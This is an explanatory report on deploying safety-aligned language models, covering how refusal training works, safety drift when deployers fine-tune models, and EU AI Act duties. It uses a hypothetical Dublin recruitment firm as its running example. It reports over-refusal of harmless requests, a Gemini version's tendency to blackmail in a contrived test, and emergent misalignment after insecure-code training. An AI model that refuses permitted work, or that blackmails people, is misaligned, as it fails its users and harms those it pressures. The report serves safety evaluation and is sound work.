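# Deploying safety-aligned language models: legal duties and recommended safeguards

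## What does it mean to deploy a safety-aligned model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on enormous collections of text, then train them further to refuse harmful requests and follow the company's rules of conduct. A model with that further training is a safety-aligned model, and the organisation that trained it is its developer. People can use such a model in the developer's own product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or through another organisation, such as a bank, hospital or employer, that has put it to use for its staff or customers. This other organisation is the deployer.

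Deployers seldom use a model exactly as it arrives. They write instructions for it and connect it to their records. Some train it further on their own data, and some download it and run it on their own machines. Each of these choices affects which protections against harmful output stay in place and who can notice when one fails. AI laws also assign these organisations to roles with different duties, and those roles do not always match the technical differences between deployments.

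### How training teaches a model to refuse

Language models are usually first pre-trained on general text, where they learn language and facts about the world (*Suan*, 2026). Some of what they learn is unwelcome because the text includes toxic and dangerous material. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that models have reproduced bomb-making instructions and racist speeches.

In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example requests with good answers, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until its answers resemble the examples. For safety, some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal.

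The last stage works on preferences. Human raters compare several answers to the same request and rank them. In OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model whose history *RISA* (2026) recounts, a second model learned from such rankings to score answers, and reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards high-scoring ones. The name for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, drops the scoring model and learns straight from pairs of answers. In safety training the preferred answer, *y<sub>c</sub>*, is a refusal and the rejected one, *y<sub>r</sub>*, is the harmful reply. For a request *x*, training tries to make this quantity small:

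$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π<sub>0</sub> is the probability it gave before this stage began. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The quantity shrinks as the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful reply. The formula does not set the harmful reply's probability to zero, and the training pairs cover only a sample of the requests people will type.

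The model itself can supply some of the feedback that human raters would otherwise give. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" method, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the model uses a written set of principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training.

All of these methods produce a tendency to refuse, which is weaker than a rule. One reason is that the model learns from examples what makes a request harmful, and it also picks up incidental features of those examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call the cues that set off a refusal "refusal triggers" and find that they include harmless wording that happened to appear in harmful training requests. So an applicant who asks a recruitment assistant how to explain an old drug conviction could get a refusal because of the word "drug". More safety training can make this over-refusal worse. *RISA*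 cites earlier work in which a few safety examples made models safer, but too many made them refuse safe requests.

The mechanism behind a model's refusals also varies with the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with three methods: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and a form of preference training. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, could be corrected with small edits and did not reduce general ability. No method achieved all three goals, and they warn against treating current training as a reliable defence. Their models had only eight or nine billion weights, so the result applies only loosely to the strongest commercial systems. It applies more directly to a deployer that wants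 a model small enough to run itself.

A leading model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can also change between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A deployer's own fine-tuning can also weaken refusal substantially, as *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) notes based on earlier experiments.

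### Safeguards around the model

Because trained refusal is unreliable in edge cases, developers and cloud companies add other safeguards, which can matter a great deal. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

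The simplest safeguard around a model is an instruction in its system prompt, the text placed before every conversation to describe the model's job and what it should avoid. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its own chat product, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. A deployer that builds its own application writes its own system prompt, so it has to come up with those instructions itself. The instructions also depend on the model following them, which it may fail to do.

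A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that scores a request or an answer and can block it regardless of what the main model would have done, so it does not have that weakness. With the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters sent risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. More than 95% of sessions involved no handover, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Filters also make mistakes, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's filters will block some harmless work.

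Other safeguards include monitoring and account rules, such as usage policies, vetting and the threat of suspension. Monitoring is needed because some misuse is invisible in any one message. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people who probe safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts. Detecting such patterns generally requires storing messages, and by default OpenAI keeps monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Many deployers dislike this because they hold confidential records. To address this, OpenAI proposes an automated system that looks for patterns across stored messages and sends the company only the type and severity of an alert.

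A deployer that runs a model's weights outside the original service keeps the safeguards built into the model but loses those that the service's operator provides around it.

### From developer to user

There are usually two other organisations between the developer and the user. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop the non-profit held with GitHub, distinguishes developers, "adapters" that modify models, hosting services and application builders. One company can fill several of these roles. The workshop's organisers worried that with so many parties involved, some responsibilities could go unmet, which is plausible because knowledge is divided among them.

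The developer knows the model best but often has the least information about how people use it. It chooses the training data and the rules of conduct, and it can also monitor traffic if it sells access directly. When a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may lose that ability. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies each model into accounts that the developer cannot access, so the developer cannot see logs or customers' messages. Microsoft likewise does not share prompts and answers with OpenAI when it hosts OpenAI's models.

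There are exceptions, and they change. In June 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on AWS had to accept data retention that took their data outside AWS's security boundary. By November, AWS's terms were different. Under *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself stores that model's traffic for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review flagged items, and does not share the stored data with the developer. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that on Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic remained a data processor in its own right for Claude, and its safety staff could receive flagged content. There was then no option to keep the processing within Europe, and a consultant said that a big Dutch bank had barred Claude on that platform as a result. A deployer that wants to know who may read its customers' messages has to check the current terms for the specific model and cloud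 it uses.

The cloud host runs the model and sees messages as they pass. Microsoft filters them in real time, at thresholds the customer can configure, and samples suspicious traffic for review. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the human reviewers are also located there. A host usually doesn't know who the end user is. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that in November 2026 Google began letting deployers attach an anonymous label for each user to their requests. Google can then trace a violation to one person and need not act against the deployer's whole project.

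The deployer writes the system prompt, decides which documents and tools the model can reach, and knows what happens to the output afterwards. Neither the developer nor the host can tell from the text alone whether a ranking of ten names decided who got an interview. The user sees the reply and controls only their own messages. Some developers build these roles into the model's rules of conduct. Anthropic, for example, has Claude distinguish between Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its service, and end users. Operators may adjust Claude's default behaviour within limits that Anthropic sets.

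### Three forms of deployment

The forms of deployment differ in who runs the model and whether the deployer changes its weights.

| | A: hosted model, instructions only | B: hosted model, fine-tuned | C: open-weight model, run by the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that remain | Trained refusal; the developer's or host's filters, account rules and monitoring | The host's filters, account rules and monitoring; its tests of the tuned model; trained refusal, possibly weaker | Trained refusal as published |
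| What the deployer can remove | Its own instructions; some filter settings and some human review, often only with approval | The same, plus some of the trained refusal, on purpose or by accident | Everything, trained refusal included |
| What the deployer must supply | Instructions for the task; checks on how staff and customers use the output | The same, plus suitable training data and its own safety tests after tuning | All filters, access rules, logs, monitoring and updates, as well as the checks under A |

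In form A, the deployer can weaken some safeguards but can rarely disable them entirely. Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of stored logs and human review, but it may still review their traffic automatically. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the policy for its strongest models, lets eligible customers temporarily avoid the normal 30-day retention of messages, but the real-time filters and usage policy still apply to all their traffic.

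Form B takes little effort. The deployer uploads a file of sample requests with the answers it would like, the host trains a private copy of the model on them, and the deployer calls that copy instead of the original. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples and suggests starting with fifty. OpenAI then tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harm, such as harassment, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks it if it fails too often in any category. OpenAI still advises customers to run their own tests, which is good advice because such categories do not cover whether a model ranks job applicants fairly.

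Under Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an early version for GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, Microsoft screened the training data for harmful content before fine-tuning, then checked the tuned model in simulated conversations. Customers could not change the thresholds. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, ordinary users in the deployer's organisation may train a model, but only an owner may put it into service. No other customer can use the tuned model, but it stays on the host's machines. Whether fine-tuning makes the deployer a "provider" under EU law, with heavier duties, is a separate legal question.

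Vendors are changing what they offer for form B. OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. A tuned copy stops working when its base model is shut down, and GPT-4.1, one of the models customers could tune, shuts down on 14 January. Google, by contrast, made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, with European hosting. Gemini 4 models had already gone on sale earlier that month, so a deployer that wants fine-tuning may have to use a previous-generation model.

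In form C, the deployer obtains the weights and runs them on machines it owns or rents. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that customers who download a model are responsible for how they process data with it. The developer has little influence left. It can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, though this is hard to enforce, and it can publish guidance and tools such as Meta's Llama Guard, a free model that deployers can use as a filter. It cannot recall the model. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* points out that after an open release, developers effectively cannot shut down the systems that others build from the weights.

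An open-weight model can be deployed in form A instead of form C. Google runs a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a service, which is form A for a customer who only writes instructions. Such a service may still have weaker safeguards. AWS, for example, stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's other models but not for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family.

### The example: a recruitment firm in Dublin

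A hypothetical recruitment firm has its office and staff in Dublin. Some of its clients are employers in Colorado, and people there apply for jobs through the firm. The firm offers an assistant under its own name, built on a safety-aligned model. The assistant answers applicants' questions about vacancies and the hiring process, and it ranks the applications for each vacancy. Recruiters see the ranking before they choose whom to put forward to the client.

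In version A, the firm uses a hosted model through a cloud company and gives it only a system prompt, the job description and the applications.

In version B, the firm fine-tunes a hosted model on its past correspondence with applicants and on past applications paired with the recruiters' decisions. The cloud company still runs the tuned model. Nobody at the firm intends to change how the model handles harmful requests.

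In version C, the firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented machines that its own staff manage. It starts with the published weights and can train them on the same records at any time. No outside company filters or monitors what the assistant writes.

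## Does a model stay safe after a deployer fine-tunes it?

Fine-tuning often makes a safety-aligned model more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. This is usually called safety drift, which means a change in a model's safety behaviour caused by an alteration that was not meant to affect it. Drift can also make a model less willing to answer them, and the subject of the training data is a poor guide to the direction or size of the change. Version B of the recruitment firm's assistant has this risk from the start, and Version C has it once the firm trains the downloaded weights on its own records.

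### The first experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that were then current, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on datasets that ordinary developers commonly used. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which does the same for questions about images. The team trained each model for one pass through the data and used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

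They then gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
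| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures for one model differ slightly because each dataset has its own system prompt. The team used the same prompt before and after training, so the prompt cannot explain the rise. A small amount of deliberately harmful data did much more damage to both models.

The loss of safety was partial and varied by topic. Both models, with every dataset, complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Larger adjustments at each training step, and fewer examples per step, generally reduced safety further. More passes through the data did not necessarily reduce it, and Qi and colleagues suspect that an overtrained model gets worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. A model can therefore do better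 on any safety score simply because it has become less competent.

Both models are long out of date, but the basic result has held up on newer ones, though the loss of safety can be slight or very large. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for measuring and repairing drift, covers 16 models fine-tuned for one pass over harmless data. Averaged across seven safety tests, 15 of the 16 refused less often than their originals, by as much as 64.5 percentage points. *SafeGene* (2026) reports a much milder average effect, with the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer rising from 32.21% to 39.91% across five model families and four tasks.

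### Models for medicine, law and customer service

Alpaca and Dolly are only stand-ins for the data deployers train on. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) analysed the safety behaviour of 100 models, some of them widely deployed fine-tunes for medicine and law and others controlled adaptations of open models, alongside the originals. The deployed models show what organisations actually run. Their makers may have changed several things at once, however, and the controlled adaptations make it easier to attribute a change in safety to the fine-tuning itself.

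The team ran general safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and others specific to the field. Harmless fine-tuning produced large changes in scores, and models frequently improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others.

These results are more mixed than the 2023 table, where every row moves the same way, and they are harder for a deployer to interpret. If all the benchmarks fell together, a deployer could detect the problem with any one of them. When they disagree, a vendor can truthfully advertise a medical model as safer than the original while a critic truthfully calls it less safe. Refusing to help with a crime, not giving dangerous advice, and treating groups of people alike all count as "safety" here, but there is no strong reason for them to change together. Training on clinical questions could plausibly make a model better at spotting a dangerous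 dose and also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Khan and colleagues criticize the practice of testing only the base model and assuming that the result holds for every model built from it. Their evidence suggests that it doesn't, and they argue for retesting each fine-tuned model in the setting where people will use it. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* covers failures both within and outside the model's field, so a legal assistant that passes a legal safety test still needs a general one.

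Two other studies of medical models show how much safety results can depend on the test. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical's unsafe-answer rate was 59.6 percentage points higher than that of its original model. JSL-Med-Sft-Llama-3-8B was 10.1 points worse than its original, while Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B was safer, with a rate of 23.9% compared with 59.7% for its original. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tests models that control a care robot, reports the opposite for two of these families, with UltraMedical consistently safer than its original and Aloe less safe. Differences in model size or version may explain some of the reversal, but someone choosing a medical model by family name could find published support for either one.

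The improvement also depends on which model Aloe is compared with. Aloe's makers put safety examples into its training data, and *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* plausibly credits those examples for the improvement. But Aloe appears to have started from the plain pre-trained Llama, without Meta's refusal training, which left a lot of room to improve. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a model that already refuses well would keep doing so after fine-tuning.

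Ordinary accuracy tests give little warning that fine-tuning has made a model less safe. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with a medical fine-tune of the same model. The fine-tune did worse on every safety-related measure, including logical stability and fairness between demographic groups, and one failure rate rose from 0.273 to about 0.50. Its scores on clean, straightforward cases did not reveal these problems.

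The experiment closest to the Dublin firm's version B is in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, which trained open models with up to eight billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking-support service. On average, the original models gave a strong refusal to 42.6% of harmful test requests, already a low rate. After training, the figure dropped to single digits. The damage was worst when customers' personal details remained in the data. A recruiter's correspondence is full of such details and has a similarly helpful tone, so the firm should expect its model to refuse fewer harmful requests after training too, though the drop may not be the same size.

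The firm also has concerns beyond refusal, because its assistant ranks applicants. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) found that training on programming exercises made a model better at Python but also raised its score on a test of stereotype bias, under every standard method of picking the training examples. Training for medical exam questions lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In another setting, fine-tuning improved the behaviour being tested. A firm that ranks applicants would have good reason to re-check how its model treats women or migrants, even after training on something as seemingly unrelated as programming exercises.

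Fine-tuning can also weaken filters. Some deployers use a "guard model", a filter that is itself a language model, and may want to tune it to their own material. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that harmless training on Alpaca raised the overall attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%. In version C, a firm that tuned its assistant and its filter could weaken both.

### What a single test score is worth

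*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the Dublin firm reasons to be careful if it tests its tuned model once and gets a reassuring result. The team, from Canada's National Research Council, did the study on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and on a subset of Alpaca, each with 14,624 examples. They did every run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The team saved a copy after each of five passes through the data and, with some extra runs on self-generated data, ended up with 150 model versions.

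Each version then responded to the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark with 44 categories of risk. Another language model judged whether each answer substantially helped with the request. Fine-tuning considerably raised the share of helpful answers in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over Dolly scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, which is roughly 321 or 361 requests fulfilled with the same data and settings.

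Some of the variation arises because language models usually pick each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. When the team gave the same model the same requests five times, the score varied, and it varied more after fine-tuning. Given an identical request to insult Asian students in two runs, a fine-tuned Llama rebuked the user in one and produced xenophobic abuse in the other. Higher temperature raised Llama's average harm score but made no visible difference for Mistral. Llama's score ranges at different temperatures overlapped so much that a team with only one run could have concluded the opposite.

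The judge also introduces error. In SORRY-Bench's own tests, its automatic evaluator reached 81% agreement with human raters, by a measure that corrects for chance. Its yes-or-no verdict also doesn't measure how harmful an answer is. When asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at dinner, the fine-tuned Llama wrote a bland sentence about the economy and the fine-tuned Mistral wrote a list of abuse, yet each counts as a fulfilled request. Across hate-speech requests, fine-tuning made Mistral's answers more toxic, while Llama's toxicity changed less even though Llama was complying more often.

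Test scores can vary with the random seed used in training, so a firm that retrains its model needs to test the new copy even if the data are the same. Scores can also vary between repeated tests of the copy already in service. The firm can reduce the effect of this variation by running the test several times at the temperature its applicants will get.

The number of questions also sets a limit. If the 440 requests count as a random sample of what people might ask, a score of 0.78 has a 95% margin of error of about four points:

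$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{440}} \approx 0.039$$

So clearing a pass mark by two points doesn't mean much, and small tests provide even weaker evidence. If the firm writes its own 50 questions and sees no harmful answers, it can rule out only failure rates above roughly 6% (with 95% confidence). With several thousand applicants, even a lower rate could still produce many harmful answers.

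Fraser and colleagues tested only in English and on one benchmark. They make a solid case for repeated runs, but their spread of 0.73 to 0.82 shouldn't be taken as a general margin, because small models may be noisier than larger ones.

### When a narrow bad habit spreads

The studies so far used harmless training data and measured how much refusal survived. In 2025, Betley and colleagues, whose work Fraser and colleagues summarise, found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also behaved badly in reply to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in models both with and without safety training, so the loss of trained refusals can't fully explain it.

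The follow-ups suggest that ordinary tests can miss the problem. *Narrow fine-tuning erodes safety alignment in vision-language agents* (2026) describes the same spread in Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that handles images and text, after training on narrow harmful data. The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Misalignment rose steadily with the add-on's "rank", which sets how much it can change the model. At rank 128, misalignment reached 70.71 on tests that combined images and text, substantially more than on text alone. A firm whose assistant reads scanned CVs would therefore want to include images in its safety test.

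Checking the training file for bad examples may not be enough either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), an informal research update from Google DeepMind, examined a version of Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. The model had some odd traits that other models lacked, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a very contrived test scenario. Engels and Nanda traced both largely to the "teacher", the model that had written the training answers. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed the traits, but deleting those prompts did not. They still don't know what in the data carries the behaviour.

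This matters because many deployers save effort by having one model write training examples for another. It also matters for the Dublin firm, because some of its past hiring decisions may have been unfair, and a model trained on them could learn the unfair pattern. None of these experiments used hiring records, so we can only guess whether that would affect the model's other behaviour.

### Why harmless training weakens refusal

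One explanation concerns the first few words of an answer. Because a model writes fragment by fragment, the probability of a whole answer *y* to a request *x* is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each fragment of text a model writes depends on the request and on everything the model has already written. An answer that opens with "I can't help with that" therefore tends to continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure, here is how" tends to comply. If safety training mainly changes how likely each opening is, a little further training on answers that all begin by complying could reverse that change. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Qi and others in which alignment mostly affects the early part of the output. This explanation also fits the conclusion Qi and colleagues reached in 2023, that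 safety training makes fairly superficial changes to a model, because so little data could undo it.

This account fits the loss of refusals well. It explains less about stereotype bias or truthfulness, which don't involve refusals, and it doesn't explain why one harmless dataset does far more damage than another.

The older explanation is that the model may forget its safety training, since neural networks often lose some of what they learned before when they learn new material. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having Llama write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then training it on those answers. The model ended up far less harmful than after training on the human-written answers, and after one pass over the Dolly questions it was even slightly safer than at the start. They conclude that new content makes the model less safe, rather than the fine-tuning process itself.

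Their test does rule out the mechanics. It is weaker evidence for forgetting in particular, because a model has almost nothing to learn from its own answers. Fine-tuning pushes the weights θ in the direction that makes the training answers more probable. If those answers are random samples from the model itself, the pushes cancel out on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

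This is exactly true only at the start of training and for answers sampled at a temperature of 1. Still, it means the self-written data should do little harm under any of the explanations, including the one about opening words.

When fine-tuning makes a model less safe, the direction in which it moves the weights appears to be what matters, and the size of the change alone explains little. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares a real fine-tune with two random weight changes of the same size in every part of the model. The fine-tune raised the rate of unsafe Korean answers, as measured by a guard model, by 14.1 points. The random changes moved it by +0.3 and −0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

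A general loss of ability doesn't explain the rise either. When the researchers applied only a quarter of the change from fine-tuning, the unsafe rate still rose by 4.0 points, with no detectable fall in the model's task score. In another run, a multilingual model trained on 400 news summaries became clearly better at summarising, but its unsafe rate in Korean still rose by 4.5 points. Training on 400 examples takes very little computing power, which is the measure the EU uses to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. These runs were exploratory and relied on a guard model's judgements, which the researchers treat as open to question.

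Wang and colleagues tried to identify the harmful direction. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safety preferences, and took the difference between each copy's weights and the original θ<sub>0</sub> as a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and measured at each step *t* how far the weights had moved along each direction *V*:

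$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} \right\rangle$$

Movement along the danger direction grew throughout training, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. The safety score, which comes from a separate model that rates the answers, fell only from about 5 to 4 while the danger measure rose from 0 to 6. It then dropped below 1, even though the weights were changing more slowly by then. This fits an earlier suggestion that an aligned model sits in a "safe basin", a region of weight settings within which its behaviour stays safe. Extrapolating from the small drop in safety after a short training run can therefore underestimate the drop after a longer one.

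The danger direction may have a simpler explanation, though. The harmful copy and the harmless run both came from supervised fine-tuning on requests with compliant answers, so part of what they share may just be a tendency to answer any request. In that case, the measurement precisely describes how the model becomes more compliant, but doesn't explain why some data make it compliant faster.

Wang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hsiung and others that links the loss of safety to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the data used for safety training. The intuition is that the more a task resembles the safety examples, the more directly fine-tuning overwrites what the model learned from them. For example, applicants ask recruiters about criminal records, disabilities and visas, and the right answer is usually a helpful one. Fine-tuning a model to answer such questions openly means training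 it on data similar to its safety examples.

*SAFE-DRIFT* offers some support. In its medical setting, most of the examples that helped with the exam questions also shifted the behaviour the researchers wanted to preserve, so limiting the drift reduced accuracy somewhat. Other methods that try to keep safeguards intact during tuning may face the same problem. But overlap in subject can't fully explain the harm. He and colleagues (2024), cited by Fraser and colleagues, found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting tended to do the most harm. A list of recipe steps has nothing in common with a safety example, except perhaps that it resembles the step-by-step instructions a harmful answer might contain.

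The evidence that direction matters more than size seems the strongest, and several of the explanations could be true together. None of them yet lets a deployer tell by inspecting a dataset that it is safe to train on. *SafeTune* found that drift across its 16 models varied with both the model and the subject, and it also concludes that deployers should measure each copy they put into service.

### Larger and newer models

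Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Fraser and colleagues tested models with one and seven billion weights, Wang and colleagues' main example had eight billion, and the largest model in the booking-support study also had eight billion. A firm would choose a model of about that size for version C, so the results apply fairly directly there. They are a less reliable guide to version B with a tuned copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

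Size alone does not seem to keep a model safe after fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which deliberate retraining removed nearly all refusals from Llama 2 models, including the 70-billion-parameter version. Those models are now several years old, and an experiment that removed refusals on purpose provides little evidence of how much safety a large model loses by accident. Engels and Nanda's work on Gemini shows that fine-tuning can still pass on unwanted traits in a leading developer's model, but they studied the developer's own training, not a customer's.

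In the most direct evidence on a newer commercial model, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on Dolly and Alpaca. They suspect that OpenAI had built safeguards into the tuning service, and the training log recorded a safety evaluation. Partway through, OpenAI also flagged their account for generating political campaign text, almost certainly because the benchmark included questions on political persuasion. Outsiders cannot tell whether the weights themselves were robust to fine-tuning or the service corrected for its effects. The difference hardly matters to a version B customer as long as the host keeps those measures in place, but in version C the firm has only the protection that the weights themselves provide.

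## What does the EU AI Act require of deployers?

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer's duties depend mainly on what it uses an AI system for. A company that uses a model to rank job applicants has far more duties than one that uses the same model to summarise its own meetings. Whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals has little effect on these duties. It matters more for a provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

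The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The definition applies to whole systems, so in the Dublin example the system is the assistant, which includes the hosted language model. An organisation can be both deployer and provider of the same system. The Dublin firm is probably both, even in version A, because it assembled the assistant and runs it under its own name. How Article 25 divides a provider's duties is a separate question. Because the firm is based in the EU, the Act also covers its ranking of applicants for jobs in Colorado.

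### The timetable

The Act became law in 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would need were delayed. The dates below come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

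| Date | Deployers | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Applies now, since 2 February 2025 | Support for staff AI literacy (Article 4, softened in July 2026); the first eight bans (Article 5) | The same |
| Applies now, since 2 August 2026 | Labels on deepfakes and some published text; notice of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (Article 50) | Notice that people face an AI system; machine-readable marks on generated content |
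| Applies now, since 2 December 2026 | Ban on using AI to make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | Ban on supplying systems meant for this, or systems with inadequate safeguards against it; end of the extra time that older systems had for marking content |
| From 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit (Article 26); a fundamental rights assessment for some deployers (Article 27) | The full high-risk requirements for the same uses |
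| From 2 August 2028 | Article 26 duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | The full high-risk requirements for the same products |

Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems already in use on the relevant high-risk date are exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly, though the Article 5 bans still apply. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so it could matter a great deal to the Dublin firm. Recital 39 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles) extends it to later copies of the same type and model, so a recruiter could apparently buy an exempt ranking tool in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

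The Act defines a "substantial modification" but not a "significant change" in design. Rewording one line of the system prompt presumably isn't a significant change, but replacing the underlying model might be. A version A firm will eventually have to replace its model, because developers retire their hosted models. If that counts as a significant change, the firm will lose the exemption when it does so.

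### Staff training

Article 4 binds every provider and deployer, whatever they use AI for. The original wording required them to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. Since July 2026 they only have to take measures to help these people develop that literacy, without having to guarantee a particular level. The measures should take into account what staff already know and whom the system affects. The European Union justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller companies.

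The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. For the Dublin firm, an hour's training on what the ranking is based on and how much it can vary between runs would probably satisfy Article 4, but it may not be enough for recruiters to use the ranking well.

### Banned uses

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, lists nine banned practices. Several of them concern policing or databases of faces, and most deployers will never come near them. Others are closer to ordinary business:

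- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

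These bans apply to a deployer's use of a system as well as to its supply, regardless of how good the model's refusals are.

The assistant in version A reads applications and answers questions, which breaches none of these bans, but the firm could breach them by adding features. A tool that judged applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in video interviews could fall under the emotion ban, since a job interview may well count as part of the workplace. Marking applicants down for years of unrelated social-media posts would come close to social scoring.

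### Intimate images and child sexual abuse material

The ninth ban, on AI nudification tools, has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It followed a scandal earlier in 2026, when users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, were able to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

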